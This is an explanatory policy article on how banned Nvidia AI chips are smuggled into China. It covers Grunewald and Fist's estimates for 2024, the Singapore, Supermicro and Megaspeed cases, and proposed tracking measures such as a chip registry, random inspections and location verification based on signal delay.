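# AI chip smuggling to China: the estimates and enforcement proposals of Tim Fist, the Institute for Progress and co-authors

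## How do banned Nvidia chips reach China, and who has studied it?

AI chip smuggling into China means shipping advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models, to China without the licence that US export controls require. Almost every recorded case involves Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), such as the H100, which are usually installed eight to a server. Chinese buyers want them because the chips they can buy legally are worse. In mid-2025, the think-tank researchers Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that the best banned chip had about seven times the training performance of the best chip Nvidia could legally sell to China, and two to three times that of the best Chinese chip.

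### What the controls forbid

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. Its controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, when exporters began to need a licence to send China any chip that reached both a threshold for computing performance and one for the speed of the links that join chips into a cluster (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both. Grunewald and Aird (2023) recount in *AI chip smuggling into China* that Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions with slower links for the Chinese market, and that Chinese technology companies placed orders worth about $5 billion.

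BIS closed that opening in October 2023 by changing the thresholds. It also extended the licence requirement to companies located elsewhere but headquartered in China. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market, the H20, had far less computing power. The US government restricted it in April 2025, then said in July that it would license sales. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200, an improved H100, to approved Chinese customers case by case. The newer Blackwell generation stayed barred, and exporting an H200 to China without a licence is still illegal.

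US export rules still apply to a chip after its first sale. A genuine Malaysian company could lawfully buy H100s in 2024, but neither it nor anyone who bought from it could send them on to China, which export lawyers call a re-export, without a US licence. Grunewald and Aird count only hardware that crosses the Chinese border as smuggled, so their definition excludes chips that a Chinese company rents in a foreign data centre.

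BIS can fine violators, seize goods and refer criminal cases to the Justice Department. It can also put a company on its Entity List, which bars the company from receiving US-controlled goods without a licence. It has few officers abroad to check on buyers and leaves most screening to the firms that sell the chips.

### The authors and their papers

Erich Grunewald, a former software engineer, works on computing policy at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Tim Fist worked on AI chips and software before moving into policy. By 2025 he was director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on science and innovation. He also held an adjunct post at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which works on defence and foreign policy.

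IAPS published the first of their studies on 4 October 2023. Grunewald and Michael Aird, then the institute's acting co-director, wrote it without Fist. Smugglers were probably moving hundreds of chips a year at the time, and Grunewald and Aird asked how far that could grow if people linked to the Chinese state tried to smuggle chips on a large scale. Twenty days later, CNAS published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper in which Fist and Grunewald condensed the research and added a costed plan for registering and inspecting chips.

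Their second CNAS paper, published in June 2025, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. By then journalists had described smuggling on a scale that the 2023 work had treated as a possibility. IFP did not publish either paper. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has funded a great deal of AI safety research, supported both. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy, so the conclusions are the authors' own.

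### Where the sellers lose sight of a chip

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips Nvidia designs, and contractors in Asia test and package them. Grunewald and Aird, who worked out this sequence from Nvidia's regulatory filings, thought large-scale diversion was unlikely at this stage. Nvidia tracks its goods closely until it sells them, and chips not yet tested or packaged are less useful to a thief.

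Most Nvidia chips go to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro (Super Micro Computer), which build them into finished machines. A customer who wants a large number talks to both the server maker and Nvidia, and Nvidia decides who gets how many and when, even if the purchase order goes to the server maker. Nvidia therefore knows these customers by name. It has much less information after delivery, because a customer who passed every check can still ship the machines elsewhere.

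Smaller buyers go to distributors and have little or no contact with Nvidia. A server may then pass through several distributors and resellers, each of which often knows no buyer beyond the firm it sells to. If the last firm is a shell company, which exists only on paper, none of the earlier sellers has dealt with the real buyer. Grunewald and Fist believe that most smuggling starts after the distributors have sold the servers. Nvidia has said it insists that its customers and partners obey the export rules, but a distributor's promise to do so does not bind later buyers.

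Smugglers mostly want whole servers, because these are ready to use and already contain the scarce networking parts that connect the chips. Loose chips also seem to cross the border. Chinese retailers have advertised servers from Chinese makers with banned Nvidia chips inside, which suggests that someone brought in the cards or modules and assembled the servers in China.

### Two routes into China

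Grunewald and Aird estimated an 80 percent chance that anyone who wanted more than 25,000 Nvidia GPUs a year would have to buy them either in modest lots from many distributors or in bulk from Nvidia and the server makers. The two routes in the 2025 paper developed from these two methods.

In one method, smugglers set up shell companies in third countries. Each company buys a small number of chips from resellers and sends them on to China under a false description. The small orders attract little attention, and a shell company is cheap and quick to replace, while investigators may need years to expose one. The method is hard to scale because smuggling many chips this way takes many vendors and many orders.

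The second route uses a front company, which, unlike a shell company, does real business. A cloud provider in South or Southeast Asia rents computing power to real customers, orders chips from a server maker or from Nvidia, and sends some of them to China. Local demand for cloud computing makes its large orders plausible, but it has to keep some of the chips because an empty data centre would look odd. This route takes more money and planning than using a shell company, and large buyers face stricter vetting. Grunewald and Fist thought it was the rarer method. They gave a 75 percent chance that only the shell-company route was in serious use in 2024, and a 20 percent chance that both were.

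They worked from press reports. In 2023, reporters found dealers selling tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s, which could have entered China before the ban. A year later, dealers were selling H100s by the hundreds or thousands. The authors say the H100 reached the market after the controls took effect, so these chips could not have come from a stockpile built before the ban.

The most detailed of these reports concerns an order worth $120 million. The Information, a technology news site, published it in August 2024 after interviewing eight smugglers, as well as distributors and Nvidia employees, and reviewing procurement documents. As Grunewald and Fist retell it, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped the company set up a Malaysian shell company with a website to hide its nationality, and rented space in a Malaysian data centre.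 The servers stayed there for some weeks in case Nvidia staff came to inspect them, and then went to China.

The price works out at $50,000 a chip, and at eight chips to a server the order would fill about 300 servers, a large purchase for a shell company. The case combines the shell-company buyer of the first route with the quantity and data-centre cover of the second, so the two routes are less distinct in practice than in the model. All of these details come from journalists and their informants, and the paper names neither the buyer nor the broker.

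### The later cases

Three investigations have since made more of the trade public. All three involve Southeast Asia, and two centre on Singapore. In 2023, Grunewald and Aird had listed Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand among the ten most likely places for re-export.

Singapore had drawn suspicion early because it made up 18 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue in 2024. Grunewald and Fist doubted that Southeast Asia could use so many chips, since only about 300 AI companies had started there between 2013 and 2024. But Nvidia says in its annual report that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices and that the products almost always ship elsewhere, so the revenue figure is weaker evidence of smuggling than it looks.

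Singapore's criminal case is stronger evidence, though it also doesn't trace the servers to China. In early 2025 Singapore charged three people with fraud over server sales that prosecutors valued at $390 million. Grunewald and Fist describe the goods as AI servers containing Nvidia chips. Hsiao (2026), in the later *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case*, is more cautious, writing only that the servers "may have contained" chips subject to US controls. Preliminary investigations traced Dell and Supermicro machines to companies in Singapore and from there to Malaysia, according to Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*.

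In July 2026 prosecutors charged four companies in the case and brought further fraud and money-laundering charges against four people. *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* (Tan, 2026) reports that they charged a fifth person in November. These charges concern 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each held the usual eight GPUs, that would be more than 7,000 chips. All of this is still unproven. Prosecutors mainly allege that the buyers made false representations when they purchased the servers, which is roughly how the shell-company route works. A conviction would establish that somebody deceived the suppliers, but it would not by itself show that the servers reached China.

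The American case is much larger and includes the only admission of guilt in the three investigations. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. The alleged scheme began around October 2023, when BIS tightened its controls. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 (Freifeld, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). The four counts include conspiracies to violate the export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026).

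The plea settles only Sun's own guilt. The $2.5 billion is still the prosecutors' figure, and the co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has moved to March 2027, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026), an article from a small business-news site.

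According to Patel, prosecutors allege that servers with H200 and B200 chips went through a shell company in Southeast Asia. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the Malaysian order, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, or fewer if they were newer, more expensive models. A shell company buying on that scale falls between the two routes, much as the Malaysian one did.

A bigger departure from the model is that the accused include people connected with the manufacturer, whereas both routes assume that the buyer deceives the seller. Grunewald and Fist had come across a hint of this in a smuggler's claim to The Information that "strong personal relationships" with sales representatives at firms like Dell and Supermicro had brought in thousands of chips. Supermicro has responded to earlier smuggling reports by saying that it follows all US export control requirements. If the charges hold, stricter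 customer screening would have done little here, because some people on the selling side would already have known where the servers were going.

Megaspeed International, a cloud-computing company in Singapore, is the closest thing so far to a test of the second route. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed in November 2026 that they had been investigating it since 2024 over possible chip diversion, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). According to the timeline in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list, and US and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed its then chief executive.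 Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

On 23 November 2026 BIS filed a rule that added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Bonifacic (2026) explains in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* that American companies, including Nvidia, now need a licence to sell technology to Megaspeed. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. That is a lower bar than a finding that they had diverted anything, and the rule contains no such finding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Singapore's police have found no offence but are still investigating.

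If the US suspicions prove correct, a 20 percent chance for the cloud route in 2024 will look low. But they are hard to prove, because a front and an honest provider look alike from outside. Both buy chips in bulk and have real customers, some of whom may be Chinese firms renting legally. The difference is whether the machines are still in the building. Megaspeed responded to press reports of missing chips by saying that it had cooperated with US inspections and took export law seriously. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) adds that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs.

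## How many chips were smuggled in 2024, and how reliable is the estimate?

The court cases cover only shipments that somebody noticed, so any total for 2024 must be inferred. Researchers who traced Western chips into Russia had better evidence because they could examine Russian military hardware that Ukrainian soldiers had collected. Grunewald and Fist note that nobody in China has a similar reason to uncover smuggling, and that Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly restrict what BIS can investigate there. They estimate that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, using a model that extrapolates from press reports.

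### From the 2023 forecast to 140,000

In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird expected hundreds of controlled chips to enter China that year, with a 95 percent interval from 25 to 5,000. In the first CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald also gave hundreds as their best guess and allowed for the low thousands.

Both papers gave larger figures for a concerted effort by people linked to the Chinese state. Fist and Grunewald thought such an effort could bring in thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, and their 2025 paper gives the earlier forecast for 2024 as a 50 percent chance of more than 12,500. Grunewald and Aird's median for 2025 was 5,500. They had lowered their figures partly because they had a general sense that smuggling is harder than it looks. Although the two papers modelled the same two routes, their medians differ by more than a factor of two, and there was very little evidence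 to constrain either.

In a June 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, eleven times the earlier median. They said the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and was more likely than not above 100,000. Elsewhere in the paper they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000, which is a stronger claim than their model supports.

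Some of that evidence concerns the motive for smuggling. Of the 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025 whose training hardware is public, only two were trained on Chinese chips. That shows demand for Nvidia's chips, but many of those chips were bought legally. DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s it bought before the ban. The press reports are more direct evidence of quantity. The founder of a Chinese start-up told the Financial Times in 2024 that there were more than 100,000 H100s in the country. Smugglers also delivered within weeks and charged only about 1.3 times the list price, which would be surprising if the chips were very scarce.

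### Counting advertisements

The authors also ran an automated search for Nvidia's H100 and H200 on the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese shopping platforms JD.com and Taobao. They then checked by hand whether each listing claimed to offer a controlled product, and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated how much stock they had, which averaged about 1,200 GPUs for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 68,400 GPUs in servers and 30,000 on cards, or roughly 100,000 in all, as of December 2024.

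This calculation applies averages from one forum to all 132 listings, including those that gave no quantity. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. They treat the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists, so the closeness of 100,000 to their median of 140,000 is only weak evidence for that median. Some listings are probably fake or offer counterfeits, and several resellers may be advertising the same servers. The largest deals probably never appear on a public site, because big buyers get better terms by negotiating directly with suppliers. The listings also show stock on sale in December, which does not measure a year's imports.

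### The model

Grunewald and Fist made the estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, using a separate calculation for each of the two smuggling routes. They gave each uncertain number a range instead of a single value, drew a random value from every range, calculated the result and repeated this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is, provided the ranges are sensible.

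To estimate how many chips were smuggled through shell companies, the authors multiplied the number of vendors selling banned chips in China by the number each one sells. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that about 70 sellers were openly advertising such chips, and it had verified 25 of them. The authors searched for vendors themselves and found a similar number. They assumed the true number could be half or double that, and used a 90 percent interval of 38 to 150 vendors. For sales, they used 17 to 1,000 chips per vendor per month.

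The estimate for the front-company route assumes that one to ten cloud providers act as fronts, that each orders 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, and that each sends 40 to 99 percent of them to China. The authors counted about ten providers in each of Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam and assumed that at most a quarter of them smuggle, which gives the upper limit of ten. They left out Malaysia, which features in most of the later cases. They capped orders at 100,000 chips because news outlets had reported orders of about that size by ByteDance and Alibaba. A diversion rate of 99 percent is hard to reconcile with a front's need to keep some of its chips.

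The authors then combined the routes, weighting them by the probabilities they had assigned: 75 percent for the shell-company route alone and 20 percent for both. The remaining 5 percent is the chance that the whole framework is wrong, which they represent as noise across many possible outcomes.

A simplified calculation illustrates how these ranges lead to a figure of about the published size. It uses geometric midpoints: the geometric midpoint of a range is the square root of its two ends multiplied together, and it suits quantities that could easily be several times too high or too low. For the shell-company route the midpoints are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month:

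√(38 × 150) × √(17 × 1,000) × 12 ≈ 118,000 chips a year

The same method gives about 63,000 chips a year for the front-company route, assuming roughly three front companies with 32,000 chips each and 63 percent of those chips diverted. Because that route has only a 20 percent chance of being in use, it raises the overall median modestly, which is consistent with the published 140,000.

In 2023, Grunewald and Aird expected more chips to be smuggled through front companies than through shell companies. Their median estimates for 2025 were 14,000 and 1,500 chips respectively. The midpoint for the shell-company route is now almost eighty times their figure, and that route accounts for most of the estimated total.

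### How much does a typical vendor sell?

The result depends most on sales per vendor, because the range for monthly sales spans a factor of almost sixty, compared with four for the number of vendors. The bottom of the sales range is 17 chips a month, or about 200 a year, which is the paper's own average per vendor from news reports. If 75 vendors each sold that many, the total would be about 15,000 chips. The midpoint in the example above is based on nearly 1,600 chips per vendor a year, about eight times the reported average.

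Grunewald and Fist had reasons to choose a higher estimate. Reporters had described single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and some sellers spoke of typical monthly orders in the hundreds. Those three orders total 9,200 chips, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 200 per vendor unless almost every other vendor sold very little. Drawing on The Information's reporting, technology-policy analyst Gregory Allen said in written testimony to a House committee that participants in eight separate smuggling networks had each provided evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million. At $50,000 a chip, those deals would amount to at least 16,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist describe the same reporting more cautiously, as interviews with eight smugglers.

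They also concede that journalists are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, so the sellers in the news may not be typical. They expect their figures to understate the difficulty of smuggling because they focused on the ways it could succeed. A total of 15,000 chips looks too low given the known orders, but the press reports don't establish that an ordinary vendor sells 1,600 chips a year.

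Purchase records could eventually replace some of this guesswork. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, has used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In one, universities and research institutions acquire the chips directly. The evidence for that pathway covers July 2025 to January 2026, so it cannot be used to correct the figure for 2024.

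### The share of China's computing power

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a 90 percent interval from 1 to 40 percent. For inference, which means running a finished model, the median was 6 percent and the interval 1 to 30 percent. Both estimates cover only computing power added that year, so they exclude China's existing stock, including the A800s and H800s it had bought legally.

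The other chips in the comparison are Nvidia's H20, still legal to export in 2024, and Huawei's Ascend series. The authors took a figure of 1 million H20s from press reports. They also accepted reports that TSMC had made 2 million to 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) for Huawei, which would be enough for 750,000 to 1.125 million of Huawei's 910C chips after losses in packaging. They added their own estimate of production by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The smuggled share would be higher if Huawei had not yet turned all those dies into working chips, and lower if the authors had counted smaller Chinese chip makers such as Cambricon.

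The percentages also depend on how much of a chip's theoretical speed its users can achieve. For training, the authors assumed 40 percent for the H100 and the Ascend 910C and 60 percent for the H20. For inference, they assumed 12 percent for the H100 and the Ascend and 80 percent for the H20, whose memory is unusually fast for its computing power. This is why smuggled chips have a smaller share of inference than of training. Using the same percentages for the Ascend as for the H100 may overstate the Ascend's usable speed, since the authors consider Nvidia's software much better than Huawei's.

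The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* attributes a higher range to Grunewald for the same year, between one-tenth and one-half of China's training capacity. The low end of that range equals the published paper's median estimate.

### Two later estimates

Two estimates published in 2026 extend the count to the end of 2025. Both use H100-equivalents, which measure chips' computing power as a number of H100s. An older A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and a B200, which smugglers began to move in large numbers in 2025, counts as about two and a half. A total in H100-equivalents can therefore be well above or below the number of chips.

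*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by the analyst Aqib Zakaria for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. For 2024, Zakaria took the CNAS median of 140,000 chips and counted each as one H100, so that figure is not an independent check on Grunewald and Fist's estimate. For 2025, he ran a similar simulation with new inputs and got a median of 312,000, with a 90 percent interval from 176,000 to 565,000. The median was 240,000 before the Supermicro charges became public, so a single case raised it by 30 percent. The interval for both years together, about 194,000 to 1.3 million, was calculated by adding the two lower ends and the two upper ends, which makes it too wide unless the errors in both years run in the same direction.

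*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a higher median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on the resale market inside China and the other on chips that went missing outside it.

The resale calculation follows the CNAS model and uses the same ranges for 2024, with 38 to 150 vendors each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI widened the ranges for 2025 and scaled up the result to account for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents. If Grunewald and Fist misjudged the size of a typical vendor, the mistake also affects this estimate.

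The diversion calculation does not depend on those inputs. Epoch AI's researchers listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, which involved about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. They discounted the list for allegations that may prove wrong and chips that may never have reached China, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. The median is about 530,000. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power on the list, and both are still open. The other cases total fewer than 30,000 chips.

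Epoch AI scales up from the detected cases by guessing that about 25 percent of the diverted computing power has been detected, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. It bases this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Each detected chip counts as four if the rate is 25 percent, but as only slightly more than one if it is 80 percent.

Epoch AI also converted all three estimates into both units, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses:

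| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The two medians for 2024 are close, at 136,000 and 169,000 chips, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The resale half of Epoch AI's estimate uses the same inputs as the CNAS estimate. The diversion half relies on two cases involving many Blackwell chips, which Nvidia launched only in December 2024. The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that A100s make up about a third of the chips in the CNAS model but a smaller share in its own. If Epoch AI is right about the CNAS model,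 ChinaTalk's one-for-one conversion overstates the computing power smuggled into China in 2024.

By all three estimates, smuggling is a substantial source of computing power for China. Epoch AI's median estimate is roughly a third of the country's total at the end of 2025. By ChinaTalk's figures, smuggled chips make up about a quarter of the hardware inside China, alongside about 460,000 H100-equivalents of legal imports and 904,000 of domestic chips. These shares are not directly comparable with the 10 percent for 2024, because they cover several years of purchases and measure chips by theoretical speed, which gives the H20 little weight.

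### What Nvidia says

Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained for years that the company's most advanced chips were not reaching China through smuggling or other diversion, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A Lawfare page for a ChinaTalk podcast episode sums up the company's answer on smuggling as "Nvidia says no". The episode's guest, Steve Burke of the hardware channel Gamers Nexus, had made a three-hour documentary tracing the trade and had found people in mainland China willing to discuss it on the record.

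Huang gave a different answer to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, telling the chairman he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR reports that this was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling into China.

He still denied that Nvidia was responsible. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" and said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he also said that he believes Nvidia never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that no company can stop smuggling alone.

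This fits Grunewald and Fist's view that most chips disappear after distributors have sold them. It does little to narrow their range, because Huang's words are equally consistent with 15,000 chips in 2024 and with 140,000. Nvidia may be able to narrow it from its own records. Epoch AI, for instance, based its entry for Megaspeed on a comparison of at least 136,000 imported GPUs with the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Similar counts for other large buyers, or location data from the chips, would directly test the half of the model that covers front companies.

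## Could chips be tracked after they leave the United States?

BIS usually finds out whether an exported chip is still where it should be by sending someone to look, which it calls an end-use check. Before a sale that needs a licence, its staff may also check that the buyer is genuine and that the application is accurate. After delivery, they may visit to see whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as promised.

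According to the 2023 CNAS paper, BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks in 2021, about nine in ten of them after delivery. Those checks had to cover every kind of product under BIS's controls. Fist and Grunewald estimated that about 1 million exported AI chips were already subject to export controls in 2023. Two years later, Grunewald and Fist found that a single BIS officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

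Checks before a sale did little to prevent smuggling in 2024, because buyers in Malaysia or Singapore needed no licence and so filed no application. In November 2026, BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

A visit after delivery only shows where the servers were that day. The Malaysian broker in the $120 million order rented data-centre space for a few weeks to get past such a visit. Small orders are also expensive to check in person, and smugglers can combine many of them into one large cluster once the servers are in China.

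In 2023, Fist and Grunewald suggested that the United States encourage officials in nine places to run their own checks: India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS would help train the inspectors, and the United States would offer something in return, perhaps in a trade agreement. Local inspectors would be cheaper and more numerous than American ones. But they would be enforcing American rules on companies that may have broken no local law, and their checks would still be one-off visits.

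### A registry and random inspections

In the same paper, Fist and Grunewald proposed a more systematic method, in which BIS would start a registry of exported chips. BIS can't tell whether a chip has gone missing unless it knows where the chip is supposed to be. Owners would report whenever they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips from the registry at random and tell their owners to submit them for inspection at short notice.

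To reduce travel, the owner would mail the chip to the nearest of 30 American commercial offices abroad. Staff there would check its identity, look for signs of tampering and use the package receipts to see where it came from. They would return it within a day or two. An owner who failed to produce the chip could face an investigation, a visit or a temporary ban on further purchases.

Random selection keeps the number of inspections low, because BIS doesn't need to find every smuggled chip to learn that large-scale smuggling is going on. Suppose that N chips are missing out of a stock of S. A chip picked at random is present with probability 1 − N/S, and n chips picked at random are all present with probability (1 − N/S)ⁿ. If BIS wants a probability p of picking at least one missing chip, the number it must inspect is:

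inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

For a stock of 1 million chips, 10,000 of them smuggled, and p = 0.9:

ln(0.1) / ln(0.99) ≈ 229

Fist and Grunewald wanted that level of confidence for every six-month period, which would take about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. If the stock grew to 10 million chips, BIS would need about 5,000 inspections a year to detect the same 10,000 missing chips.

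The method is much weaker against small operations. If only 1,000 of the million chips had gone missing, 229 inspections would have about a 20 percent chance of finding at least one. If smuggling were on the scale of the 2024 estimate, with 140,000 chips missing out of 10 million, the same number of inspections would have about a 96 percent chance.

The results would also help to estimate the number of smuggled chips. In a stock of 1 million, 15,000 missing chips would produce an average of three or four failures in 229 inspections, and 140,000 would produce about 32. Such a programme could therefore have narrowed the wide range in the authors' later estimate.

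All of these figures depend on a complete registry. BIS can't sample an unregistered chip, and a smuggler who had already sent chips to China would have no reason to register them. A dishonest owner could also report chips as lost or destroyed, although a long list of losses would look suspicious. The postal version also relies on nobody being able to get a chip back from China unnoticed before the deadline.

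Fist and Grunewald estimate that the inspections would cost about $11 million a year. Staff would account for $9.9 million of that, with three people in a central office and one in each of the 30 offices abroad, at $300,000 each including overheads. Replacement chips to lend to owners during an inspection would add $800,000, cameras and scanners $120,000, and 500 inspections at $200 each $100,000. The total works out to more than $20,000 per inspection at first. But the same staff could handle 30,000 inspections a year, so 5,000 inspections would raise the total only to about $11.8 million. A pilot using BIS's existing inspectors might cost less than $1 million.

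Data-centre operators might object to removing working chips. The authors answered that operators already replace chips that fail. They estimated that about 5 percent of A100s in heavy use fail each year, which is a hundred times the share that BIS would call in.

### The 2025 notification requirement

By June 2025 Grunewald and Fist had moved to a plan that keeps the record of where chips are but drops the inspection programme. They drafted text for BIS's Export Administration Regulations that would require a report to BIS when more than 100 controlled items change owner or location within any three months, if the change involves a foreign company or place.

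The duty falls on whoever owned the chips before the transfer. The report would include the purchase order, if there was one, and a spreadsheet with a line for each item. The spreadsheet would give:

- the item's serial number, product name and export classification, and whether the owner has declared it lost
- the name, address and telephone number of the new owner and of whoever owns or runs the new location
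- the dates on which the transfer should begin and end

Owners would have to report a transfer by the last day of the following month. An owner who sold servers on 1 March would have until 30 April, which is long enough for smugglers to move the servers elsewhere.

Grunewald and Fist argue that BIS could adopt the rule with its existing powers and budget, because the regulations already contain similar duties. They modelled their text on a reporting requirement for thermal imaging cameras. The rule would also be separate from licensing, so it would not require BIS to approve sales in advance. They expect the burden on companies to be small, since large sellers probably already have most of this information and small ones have few sales to report.

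The draft leaves some doubt about the threshold because it counts "items" in export category 4A090, which includes whole computers as well as smaller assemblies. If BIS counted a server with eight GPUs as one item, the duty would apply only above 800 GPUs, and many of the orders that reporters have described would fall below that. Even if the threshold were 100 chips, a shell company that passed on 200 chips a year, the average for vendors in news reports, would usually escape the duty.

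Such a company would be unlikely to report truthfully anyway. A report from the distributor that sold to it would be more useful, because it would give BIS the chips' serial numbers and the name of their last known owner. If one of those chips later appeared in China, investigators could start from that name. The authors also think the threat of heavy penalties or a place on the Entity List would make distributors report, though it would frighten the owners of a disposable shell company much less.

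### Measuring distance by signal delay

A register still depends on what owners choose to report. Grunewald and Fist's other proposal, location verification, would let a chip's owner prove roughly where the chip is. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a query over the internet and measures how long the reply takes.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. The measured time covers the journey in both directions, so the greatest possible distance is:

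distance ≤ 200 km × (round-trip time in milliseconds) / 2

A reply that arrives after 5 milliseconds therefore comes from a chip no more than 500 km away. The chip is usually closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. Since nothing can make the signal travel faster, a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply is weaker evidence that the chip is far away, because the network may only have been busy.

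This is often precise enough for export controls. Singapore is more than 2,000 km from mainland China, so a reply within 5 milliseconds to a server there would rule the mainland out. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in little more than a millisecond to show it wasn't in China. The system would need many servers close to the data centres in such places. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, so it can't reliably tell two neighbouring data centres apart.

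The measurement also does not reveal who is using the chip or what they are computing, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist present the limited information as an advantage for honest owners, who would disclose a rough location but nothing about their work. The security of any such system depends on protecting the chip's identity, so that no other device can answer in its place.

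A smuggled chip would most likely stop responding. The seller would then know which chip was missing and who had bought it, but not where it had gone. Chips also stop responding when they are broken or switched off, so one missing reply would be weak evidence of smuggling, but several hundred from one customer would justify an investigation.

The authors think Nvidia could add the feature to controlled chips by updating their firmware, the basic software built into the hardware. Owners would then have to prove their chips' location within a month of shipment, and again at intervals. Chips already in China would be harder to track because their owners would have strong reasons to refuse the update.

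BIS could require regular proof of a chip's location without a new law, by making it a condition of export licences. When Grunewald and Fist suggested this, most sales to Southeast Asia needed no licence. The November 2026 rules require many more licences, and BIS could attach the condition to them.

### The Chip Security Act

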